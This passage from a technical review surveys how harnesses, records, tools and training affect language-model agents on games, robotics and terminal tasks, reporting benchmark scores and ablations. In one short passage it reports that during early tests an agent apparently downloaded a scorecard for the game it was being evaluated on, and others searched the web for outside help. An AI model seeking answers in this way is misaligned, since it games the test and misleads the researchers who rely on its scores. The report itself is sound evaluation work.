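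| Model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |

The verification version came first in all four settings. If the four versions were equally good, it would do that by chance only once in 256 times. But it cost the most, between 1.8 and 3.3 times as much as the textual version.

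Requiring a program did not help on its own. With GPT-5.5, the executable version scored lower than the textual one at both levels of effort, by 7.7 and 2.8 points. Rodionov attributes the lower scores to effort spent maintaining the simulation instead of solving the game. Adding prompts to simplify raised the executable version's scores in three settings and lowered them in the weakest one, perhaps because an agent that doesn't yet understand a game can damage a half-correct program by simplifying it.

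Improving the model raised the score more than improving the record did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34.4% with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 72.5% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort. In most settings, the best and worst versions differed by much less than that.

The smaller differences are unreliable because each agent played each game only once. In one game, the verification version with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort got stuck on a wrong idea and scored 4.8, while the textual version scored 90.6. If the verification version had matched that score, its average over the 25 games would have been 3.4 points higher, which is more than the 2.3 points that separated the two versions in that setting.

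Replay checks also may not be the only reason the verification version did better. That version came with a fixed structure and ready-made tools, and an agent with a good template might do better even if it never ran a check. The study also has no version with checks but without simplification.

Rodionov then ran the textual and verification versions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a slightly improved harness.

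| Version and reasoning effort | Score (%) | Levels not completed | Actions | Cost (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, extra high | 92.3 | 5 of 183 | not reported | 32 |
| Verification, extra high | 99.0 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Textual, maximum | 96.0 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Verification, maximum | 98.8 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

At maximum effort, the textual agent completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135, so a strong model didn't need a maintained simulation to play these games well. The verification version, which did maintain a simulation, used 2,353 fewer actions than the textual agent at the same effort but about 73 million more tokens, or roughly 31,000 tokens for each action saved. That isn't worthwhile for a move in a puzzle game, but it might be if each action were a chemistry experiment or a payment that the agent couldn't reverse.

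### Schema and the public games

The best-known score for an agent that writes its own simulation comes from Schema, a harness that treats each game as a physics problem. The agent writes a function that takes the current grid and an action and returns the next grid. It tests the function against past moves, and uses it to search for a plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report scores of 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

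Both scores depend on a rule for second attempts. If the agent scored below 80 on a game, it played again with a stronger model or more reasoning effort, and the higher score counted. Rodionov's agents did not get a second attempt. A rule like this can raise scores even without a better model. Suppose an agent scores 100 on a game half the time and 40 the other half, for an average of 70. If it played again after each 40, its expected score would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 = 85.

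Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *PRO-LONG*. Their harness adds every action and every resulting grid to a log file, which the agent searches with code. The agent doesn't have to write a simulation or take notes. With both agents limited to 500 actions per game and two attempts, Schema scored 84.4% and PRO-LONG scored 82.1%, but PRO-LONG used less than a quarter as many tokens as Schema.

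Unlike a summary, a log doesn't become outdated when the world changes, because "at 12:03 the flame went out" is still true after someone relights the flame. But the agent must work out the present state from the log each time. Without code, this gets harder as the log grows, and some of these logs exceeded 320,000 lines.

With GPT-5.5, the log raised an ordinary coding agent's average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. Without the log, the agent relied heavily on notes and scripts it wrote for itself. When Fox and colleagues deleted these files after every turn, the agent's score fell by only about four points, so its notes were a poor substitute for the complete record. When the agent had the log, deleting its files made almost no difference.

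These results all come from the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 came out after the games did, so they may have seen solutions in training. Agents with web access may also look for outside help. In Rodionov's early tests, before he cut off that access, one agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material for the game it was playing. Several others tried to search the web but don't seem to have found anything useful.

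Researchers can still use public games to compare two kinds of record if the model, the games and the number of attempts are the same. Familiarity with the games would then raise both scores, though perhaps not equally. A model that partly remembers a game needs a careful record less, so these games may understate how much a record helps. They also can't show how well an agent would do in an unfamiliar game, and they can't distinguish good designs when scores are near 99%.

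### Reasoning that nobody reads

A model can also keep a record that neither the user nor the harness can read. Current models reason privately before they act, and a provider can store this reasoning and return it to the model at the next step. The harness handles it as a sealed block of data.

In OpenAI's July 2026 test, keeping this reasoning and using compaction together raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI didn't publish a separate score for each setting.

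The effect was larger still for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. ARC Prize found that, at maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 98.6% when the harness kept its reasoning and compacted the history.

ARC Prize describes the notes as unusually precise, in a shorthand that the model invented for each game. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Another lists the order in which to lengthen and shorten parts of a mechanism. A model can evidently keep a good explicit record and still lose a great deal if it keeps nothing else.

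The scores at other settings make it doubtful that the private reasoning contains something the notes lack. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the one that preserves reasoning. If that setting turns private reasoning off, there was nothing to preserve, and the whole gain must have come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. A model that keeps a fuller history can go back for a detail that seemed unimportant when it wrote its notes. PRO-LONG's log also lets an agent do this, and people can read the log.

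GPT-5.6 Sol's results also suggest that readable records help. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% on the public games. Rodionov's textual agent scored 96.0% on the same games, using the same model at the same effort in Codex, which also has retained reasoning and compaction. The agent's written description of the game may explain some of that difference, but so may Python, a folder for its files, and prompts to analyse each failed attempt. For Astra, retained reasoning and compaction were nearly enough on harder games without any of these aids.

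### What a record adds when the model makes its own

Strong models now build records without being told to. One agent in Fox and colleagues' tests had to steer two blocks through a maze at once. It wrote its own simulation, extended it as later levels introduced switches, and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. ARC Prize saw Astra do much the same in a maze with guards. The model first wrote a pathfinding program, then extended it to cover fighting and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it saw.

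For such models, a compulsory format may add little to performance. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the full checking version beat the textual one by only 2.8 points. This result comes from games that suit replay checks, because nothing moves until the player does and the same action in the same position always has the same result. In a kitchen or an office, other people change things, so a program that fails to match the record may be wrong, out of date, or right about everything except a change someone else made. None of these experiments tested a record against changes that the agent didn't cause.

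A readable record also helps people find and correct the agent's errors, whether or not it improves the score. If the kitchen agent keeps reporting that the burner is off, a person can open the table and see that the agent inferred this from knob 1 without checking the burner. They can correct that row, and a program can flag every unchecked row. If the agent's reasoning is hidden, a person can only tell the agent that it is wrong and hope that the new message outweighs its earlier conclusion.

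Correcting a record is useful only if the agent acts on the corrected version. Kim and colleagues have some evidence that a small model does. They stopped Llama 8B just after it had opened a microwave to heat an apple, and inserted different written thoughts before its next action. A relevant thought made the right action more likely, and false or conflicting ones shifted the model towards wrong actions. Llama 8B had no private reasoning, but a newer model may have one record in its notes and another in its private reasoning. If someone corrects the notes, the model may still act on the other record.

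## Tools for looking, calculating and planning

A record holds only what the agent has already observed or worked out. A harness can also give the agent tools to look up a fact, run a calculation, search for a plan or move a robot's arm. The table sorts these tools by the step they repair, with the overheating pan as an example.

| Tool | Step it repairs | What goes in | What comes out | What the model must still judge |
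|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or query | Getting a fact | A request for the pan's temperature | 184°C | Whether to ask, and what the reading means |
| Calculator or code | Following a procedure that the model can state but not carry out reliably | 184°C, rising 2°C a minute; the oil smokes at 230°C | 23 minutes left | Whether these are the right numbers and the right sum |
| Planner | Finding a sequence of actions | The present state, the possible actions and the goal | Put down the plates, walk to the hob, turn knob 2 | Whether the description is true and the goal is the right one |
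| Controller | Carrying out a movement | An instruction to turn knob 2 | Motor commands, then a report | Whether the movement worked |

ACCORD's probes are queries of the first kind. Real tools often combine several of these jobs: a navigation tool may look up a map, search it for a route and steer the robot along it. None of these tools determines whether the pan matters more than the forks.

### SayCan and LLM+P

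A language model that knows how people clean up spills may suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that can't use one. In 2022, Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google addressed this problem with SayCan. For each skill on the robot's fixed list, SayCan multiplied the probability that the language model gave to that skill as the next step by the estimated chance that the skill would succeed at that moment. The estimate was learned from robot experience and based on the current camera image.

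Suppose a user has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. (The numbers are invented.)

| Skill | Model's rating | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Use the vacuum cleaner | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

If the robot used only the model's rating, it would reach for a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying the rating by the chance of success makes it look for a sponge first. Once the sponge is in view, picking it up might have a rating of 0.6 and a 0.8 chance of success. The product, 0.48, would be the highest score, so the robot would pick up the sponge next.

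On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. Without the success estimates, it chose a correct sequence 67% of the time. The estimates measure only whether the robot can do something. If the robot can easily put a plastic bowl on a lit burner, that action gets a high estimate, and only a low rating from the language model can prevent it.

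SayCan's successors were less restricted to a fixed list of skills. In *Robo-Harness K1*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a progression from SayCan to systems that fed the result of each action back to the model or had the model write control programs, and then to current agents that command the robot directly through tool calls.

LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues published in 2023, uses the model more narrowly. A person first writes a file that lists the possible actions, the conditions each one requires and its effects. The model then translates an English description of a task into a second file, which gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. A *classical planner*, a program that searches systematically for action sequences, finds a plan, which the model translates back into English.

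In the kitchen, the rules might require a free hand to turn a knob. If the second file lists the agent as holding plates, with no free hand, the planner will add a step to put them down before turning the knob. A model that plans in prose may omit this step, but a planner rejects every sequence that breaks a rule.

In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks, GPT-4 solved 20% of the problems alone and 90% with the planner. In Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles, LLM+P solved none. LLM+P usually failed because the model's translation omitted a fact, such as which tiles adjoin. Agents that write their own simulators supply the rules as well as the starting state, so they can get either wrong.

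### Adding and removing ways to look

A model may recognise a bowl in a photograph without being able to locate it in space. In one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash named the correct bowl and plate, then swept a robot's gripper across 14 cm in six consecutive moves while trying to centre it over the bowl. The K1 harness gives a model tools to outline an object, measure the position of a point, track points as the camera or object moves, and propose grips. Li and colleagues compared it with a simpler harness, which supplied camera images and the robot's own position, on the same 60 simulated tasks with no further training.

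| Model | Simpler harness | K1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3% | 93.3% |

GPT-6 Astra gained 20 tasks and lost two. The comparison changes the whole interface, including how the model issues movements, so the researchers also removed one group of tools at a time from Gemini's harness. Over 30 tasks, the success rate fell from 70.0% to 56.7% without depth measurements, to 50.0% without outlines and the grip proposals that depend on them, and to 40.0% without tracking.

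Tracking helped Gemini even though it never called the tracking tools in 180 recorded runs. The harness updated tracked points automatically, so the benefit came from current positions that the model had not requested. Automatic updates may therefore help an agent that, like the *Civilization* players, requests information too rarely.

K1 had exact depth readings from the simulator. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra noisy depth readings and then removed parts of its harness.

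| Set-up | Tasks completed | Average number of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 9 of 10 | 16.7 |
| No depth readings | 8 of 10 | 21.0 |
| No report comparing intended and actual movement | 8 of 10 | 35.6 |
| No description of the gripper's shape | 7 of 10 | 51.6 |

Each task ran once, so a difference of one or two tasks is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that, without a report on its movements, the model made twice as many decisions, often repeating attempts without correcting the error.

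A tool's output has to be in a form that the model can use. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) added visual aids to a robot arm. Coloured depth maps and outlines of objects made little difference. But Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor around the image to get the object and distance at any point. For a walking robot, a compass reading in degrees helped in every set-up they tried, while a depth overlay did not. Perhaps the cursor and compass helped because they gave the model specific information that it would otherwise have had to work out from an image.

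A tool may also duplicate something the model already does well. In *SuperNav* (2026), a navigation agent did no better with a separate program for locating targets than when the model pointed to them itself. Replacing GPT-5.6 Terra with GPT-6 Astra in the same harness did improve the agent's performance.

An agent can do much worse when its tools report less back to it. *Scaffolding Foundation Models into Physical-World Agents Pushes the Frontier of Long-Horizon Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that uses a navigation tool to send a robot through a building. When the tool returned only the robot's final view and position, a success flag, a step count and the reason for stopping, accuracy fell by 14.9 points to 59.1%. The model, the perception tools and the limits on effort stayed the same, but the agent no longer received pictures from along the way or a structured record of past trips.

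### Code that checks for illegal moves

In one chess competition, illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had the model write a program to prevent them:

1. The model writes one function that proposes moves and another that checks whether a move is legal.
2. The program plays ten copies of the game until it makes an illegal move or crashes.
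3. The model reads up to five of the failures and revises the code. A search procedure keeps several versions and chooses which to revise next, favouring those with the most legal moves but also trying others.
4. The process stops when every move is legal or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average.

During a real game, the model chooses a move and the program checks it. If the move is illegal, the model gets a warning and chooses again. Lou and colleagues removed any lists of available moves from the games, so the program had to learn the rules from errors. In new tests on 145 games, every move the program approved was legal.

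Across 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the checker won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. In 16 single-player games, the checker raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro. The checker does not rank legal moves, so the model still has to choose among them.

Lou and colleagues then had Flash write programs that chose every move, with no model involved during play. The programs averaged 0.870 on the single-player games, slightly above GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort (0.844). However, GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in only three. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

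### Maps in Pokémon

Two attempts at the Game Boy *Pokémon* games made navigation aids a public issue in 2025. Anthropic's harness gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet screenshots, notes and a tool for walking to a chosen spot on the screen, but no map of the area beyond the screen. Anthropic reported that the model won three of the eight badges in *Pokémon Red*. On a public stream, the model spent days lost in a cave.

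Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* that May using a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. The harness read information from the game's memory and kept a text map of every tile the player had seen. The model could also call a second copy of itself, with special instructions, to work out a route. Google's technical report gives 813 hours for the first complete run and about 406 for a second, during which the harness did not change.

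The two attempts don't show how much the map helped, because the models differed too. The developer warned against using them to compare models. *General-Purpose Robotic Navigation via LVLM-Orchestrated Perception, Reasoning, and Acting* (2025) tested the effect of a map more directly by removing the map of free and blocked space from a robot agent. Accuracy fell to 33%, and 52% of runs ended without a conclusion.

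### Leaving movement to a controller

Language models are too slow to keep a legged robot upright. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing one requires about 83 corrections a second, while models without reasoning produced 0.2 to 0.4 responses a second. Even when the simulation was paused between responses, no model got a humanoid up from the floor by controlling its joints. With a trained walking controller, a model only has to choose a direction and speed.

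Robot arms don't have to balance, but gripping is also hard. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, controlling two arms with no robot training, made good decisions about the task but handled contact with objects poorly. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a model that issued every movement itself succeeded in only one of 12 attempts to put a single object in a bin. In another of the benchmark's harnesses, a trained controller does the gripping, while the model finds objects, plans, checks the grip and takes over if necessary.

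The four general models that Huang and colleagues tested in October showed the same weakness, scoring 0.39 to 0.47 on general manipulation, compared with 0.63 to 0.66 for the best systems built for robots. However, three of the four followed instructions better than any of those systems. The gap may be closing quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November, language models held the top two places in the company's index of robot performance.

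Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

| Model | Full successes | Score with partial credit |
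|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 of 100 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 of 100 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 of 100 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. These three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. Every model walked to its goal in every navigation episode. But the models put a total of only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine. The results cover only one interface, so they don't show how much of the success is due to the model rather than the interface.

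### Failures that tools leave in place

A controller can perfectly carry out a command that rests on a false belief. Berman and colleagues asked Grok 4.1 Fast to walk a real four-legged robot to a table. The model mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. LLM+P's missing tiles are the same kind of error, since the planner could not detect that the file was incomplete.

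An agent can also receive correct output and carry on as before. In one K1 run, a robot had to place a plate. The harness reported that two late corrections had achieved only 26% and 10% of the intended movement, and the plate stayed 6.7 cm out of line. The agent kept making small corrections until it ran out of steps.

Ignoring a tool is sometimes right, so this failure is hard to fix. Berman and colleagues let models accept, change or replace the movements that a trained controller proposed for a robot arm. On familiar tasks, every model did worse than the controller alone. Claude Mythos Preview overrode the controller too often and did worse than two older Claude models. On three tasks that the controller could not do at all, some older models kept following it, while Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them.

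A model that reviews a controller's proposals can improve a poor controller but make a good one slightly worse, even when its judgment is equally accurate in both cases. In an invented example, the model rejects 80% of bad proposals and 20% of good ones, and its own replacements are right half the time. If 90 of the controller's 100 proposals are good, the model keeps 72 of them and replaces 26 proposals in all, 13 of them correctly, so the number of good proposals falls from 90 to 85. If only 10 are good, the model keeps eight of them and replaces 74 proposals, 37 of them correctly, so the number rises from 10 to 45.

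A precise tool can't correct an agent that asks it the wrong question. In STOCKTAKE, a calculator would have confirmed Claude Sonnet 5's sum for how long its incoming stock would last, but not that the stock would arrive on time. Likewise, a planner given only the goal of setting the table will find the shortest route between the plates and the forks without accounting for what is happening on the hob.

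### Who gets the credit

If the harness supplies the map or the plan, a high score may be weak evidence of the model's own ability. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice between leading models. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 software repair tasks, with two runs each. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state.

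| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Scores changed by 8.5 to 13 points when the same model ran in a different harness, and by 2.5 to 5 points when a different model ran in the same harness. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models.

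That ratio depends heavily on the study's design. Zhang and colleagues chose models that scored similarly and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, and they don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. They also count reversals in model rankings in six of nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one run in 200.

In the K1 results, the relative effects of the tools and the choice of model were different because the two models were further apart. The tools added 55 points for Gemini and 30 for GPT-6 Astra. Switching from Gemini to Astra added 47 points without the tools and 22 with them, so each change added less when the other had already been made.

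Zhang and colleagues want every score to come with a *Harness Card* that lists the tools, context handling, step limits, retry rules, checks and permissions. Researchers comparing models should either use the same harness for all of them or test every combination of at least two models and two harnesses.

One objection is that deployed agents always have a harness, so a company buying a warehouse robot needs to know how the whole system performs, not how the model would do without a depth camera. Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes deployment, but argue that a score for the whole system can't support a ranking of the models themselves.

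Carta and colleagues' definition of functional grounding can apply to the whole system, so a model with a map can be grounded where the model alone is not. The system's score applies to another environment only if the harness can supply the same help there. A real robot can have a depth camera. K1's robot had one in a small trial on a physical arm, where K1 completed eight of nine tasks and a simpler harness completed one. In *Pokémon*, Gemini's harness could read the character's true position from the game's memory, but a building has no such memory for a robot's harness to read.

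The model deserves more of the credit when it builds the tool from its own observations, as ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra do with its pathfinder. AutoHarness is a mixed case because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the checker but needed many rounds of practice in each game and a search procedure that people designed.

Researchers can also test whether an agent notices when its tools or senses mislead it. In one task from Berman and colleagues, invisible walls stand between a robot and a goal it can see. The camera shows a clear path, so only the robot's failure to advance reveals the obstacle. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% on this task and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3%, even though a trained controller handled the walking.

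## Training the model in the environment

Records and tools help a model while it acts but leave its weights unchanged. If the kitchen agent discovers today that knob 2 controls the back burner, tomorrow it must read this in a note or test the knobs again. Training changes the weights, making the model more likely to choose actions that suit the environment. The table compares three ways to train the model, using the hob as an example.

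| Method | What the model practises | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Producing the expert's action, "turn knob 2" | Recorded expert runs | What happens after any other action |
| Reinforcement learning | Trying knobs and repeating what led to success | A reward and many attempts | Which action in a long run earned the reward |
| Prediction | Stating what follows "turn knob 1": the front flame goes out | Actions and their results | Which result is worth having |

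### From scores to actions in GLAM

In 2023, Carta and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method called GLAM to train a 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 model in BabyAI-Text, a grid world described in words. The model had to reach objects, carry them and unlock doors using six commands, such as "go forward" and "pick up".

GLAM doesn't let the model write its action freely. It calculates how likely the model is to produce each permitted command after the prompt, by multiplying the probabilities of the command's tokens. The command's score is the logarithm of that product. Here are three commands with invented probabilities:

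| Command | Token probabilities | Product | Score | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go forward | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 | −2.81 | 0.6 |
| Turn left | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.3 |
| Turn right | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.1 |

The last column comes from the *softmax* function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

chance of command *i* = *e*^(score of *i*) ÷ sum of *e*^(score) over all commands

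Since *e*^(−2.81) is 0.06 again, the chance of going forward is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.6. The agent picks its command at random according to these chances, so it turns right one time in ten and observes the result.

A small addition to the network estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its present position. Suppose the estimate is 0.4, and the agent goes forward and reaches its goal for a reward of 1. The result is 0.6 better than expected, so the training algorithm, PPO, adjusts the weights to make "go forward" more likely in that situation. A worse result than expected would make it less likely. PPO also limits the size of each update. If the probability of going forward was 0.6 before the update, then with a typical limit of 20%, raising it above 0.72 does not improve the training objective any further.

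GLAM's success rate reached 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A version of the network without its language training was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. General knowledge of words such as "left" and "key" therefore helped the model learn much faster from practice, even though that knowledge alone had not been enough for it to play well.

### New objects, new words and new tasks

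Carta and colleagues then changed the environment without training the model further. Unfamiliar object names made no difference, and invented names such as "faze dax" lowered the success rate by only 13%. The model seems to have learned how descriptions of position relate to movement, regardless of the object.

Changing the commands lowered the success rate far more. When "go forward" became "move ahead" and the other commands changed similarly, the rate fell by 87%, to 0.12, still above the untrained model's 0.01. In French, the trained model succeeded 2% of the time on a simple task of walking to an object, while random actions succeeded 30% of the time. On a new task that required picking up two objects in order, the trained model succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 5% for random actions, though it had not mastered similar sequences in training either.

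On the walking task, reinforcement learning also did better than imitation. The GLAM model succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 73% for a model that copied a flawless program and 69% for one that copied the GLAM model's own runs. With invented names, the figures were 74%, 63% and 70%. In that test, the GLAM model's lead over the model that copied the flawless program is clearer, because the gap between 74% and 70% is within the uncertainty of the 70% figure.

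### Learning from actions the expert did not take

An agent trained to imitate an expert sees only the situations the expert encountered, so a mistake may put it in a situation its training never covered. In 2024, Qiao and colleagues addressed agents' lack of environment knowledge by training a World Knowledge Model, which gives an agent general guidance before a task and describes its situation during the task. Researchers have since mostly trained the acting model itself.

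Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from expert runs. At each step, the model proposes several alternatives to the expert's action, and the researchers carry them out and record the results. They use these results in two ways:

- In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the result of each action, then imitates the expert.
- In *self-reflection*, the model compares the results and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce the explanation and the action together.

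In one example of self-reflection, the user wants a shirt under $20. The expert picks a blue one for $15, and the model proposes a red one for $30. The explanation is that the red shirt exceeds the budget. Explanations like this might help with the constraint prioritisation failures that Xi and colleagues describe.

The table gives success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last row uses household tasks outside the training distribution.

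| Environment | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |

Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments with all three models. The explanations also had to be based on real results. When the model learned from explanations written without knowledge of what the alternatives led to, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%.

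The method requires an environment that can be reset to the same state so that the agent can try a different action. A simulated shop allows this, but a real one may not let an agent place an order, observe the result and then return to the state before the order.

### Predicting what the environment will do

Several teams in 2026 combined prediction with reinforcement learning. Most used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO makes the actions in those two more likely and the actions in the other six less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

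*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) also trains agents on their failed attempts. The agents type commands into a computer terminal, which returns file lists, error messages and test results. ECHO still rewards success, but it also trains the model to predict the terminal's output. On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult tasks, each attempted five times, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 5.2% of attempts when trained with GRPO alone and 10.8% with ECHO. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 2.7% to 5.2%, or from 12 successful attempts to 23. A third model, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert runs, improved only from 7.6% to 7.9%.

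ECHO also reduced Qwen3-8B's average number of turns from 24.3 to 19.8 and the number of tokens it wrote by 30%. With ECHO, Qwen3-14B used 13% fewer tokens but took slightly more turns.

When Shrivastava and colleagues gave prediction four times its usual weight in training, some models collapsed into producing terminal output that was easy to predict but no longer useful. Training on prediction alone, with no reward, improved results on two unfamiliar sets of tasks by 5 and 10 points but lowered them by 4 points on a third.

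How the model is trained to predict also matters. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards predictions for matching the real observation in meaning rather than wording. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6% without rewarding task completion. Ordinary training to reproduce observations word for word lowered it to 2.8%. Reinforcement learning on task success reached 81.0% by itself and 87.9% when it followed the meaning-based training.

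Even a perfect prediction may be about something the agent doesn't need to know. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore have the model write down three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could change its next action. A search finds relevant evidence in other runs, and a second model uses it to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. The acting model then trains on the corrected beliefs and answered questions. The kitchen agent might ask which knob controls the back burner and learn the answer from another run in which the agent turned that knob.

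This method raised ALFWorld success from 12.0% to 24.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and only 32 expert runs to imitate, while predicting the next observation lowered it to 3.1%. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 83.1% with this method, 76.8% with next-observation prediction and 74.0% with neither. Zhang and colleagues had found that predicting observations helped everywhere they tested it, but they followed it with more imitation. Thirty-two runs may be too few to turn a good predictor back into an agent that chooses actions. The written answers are not always reliable, since three models used as judges rated only 80% of a sample as supported by the evidence.

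### Whether correct predictions cause the gains

If agents improve because they learn how the environment works, training them on false information about it should stop the improvement. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version to predict the true next observation. They trained another on real observations taken from different moments, so that opening a fridge might be followed by the contents of a drawer. They trained a third with a simulated coin flip deciding each reward. The table gives percentages for ALFWorld when the prompt listed the permitted actions.

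| Training | Predictions correct | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Mismatched observations preserved about nine-tenths of the gain in single attempts, and coin flips preserved almost three-quarters. Correct information helped, but most of the improvement didn't depend on it.

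Without training, the agent spent 24.7% of its steps repeating a cycle of observations and actions, and 63.3% of its steps produced no action that the environment could carry out. After training with coin-flip rewards, these figures fell to 1.9% and 19.5%. Che and colleagues also found that the trained models more often compared several actions before choosing one. They do not establish why random rewards would have these effects.

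A control in the earlier prediction study seems to conflict with this result. Rewarding only correct formatting raised ALFWorld success from 13.0% to just 15.1%. The two results may be compatible for a reason nobody has tested. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so a formatting reward stops changing the model once every attempt has the right format, while coin-flip rewards continue to change it.

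The audit used an older model that wasted most of its steps, so better habits alone could have improved its results a lot. The audit doesn't refute ECHO, whose comparison group had the same reinforcement learning without the prediction. But neither ECHO nor Early Experience trained a model on mismatched observations, so their gains don't prove that the models act better because they predict better.

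### Gains where trained and gains elsewhere

A trained agent is most useful if its skills carry over to environments it hasn't practised in. In March 2026, Xi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in all five. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items from recipes. BabyAI is the grid world that Carta and colleagues adapted. The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-7B, with the score in the training environment in bold.

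| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
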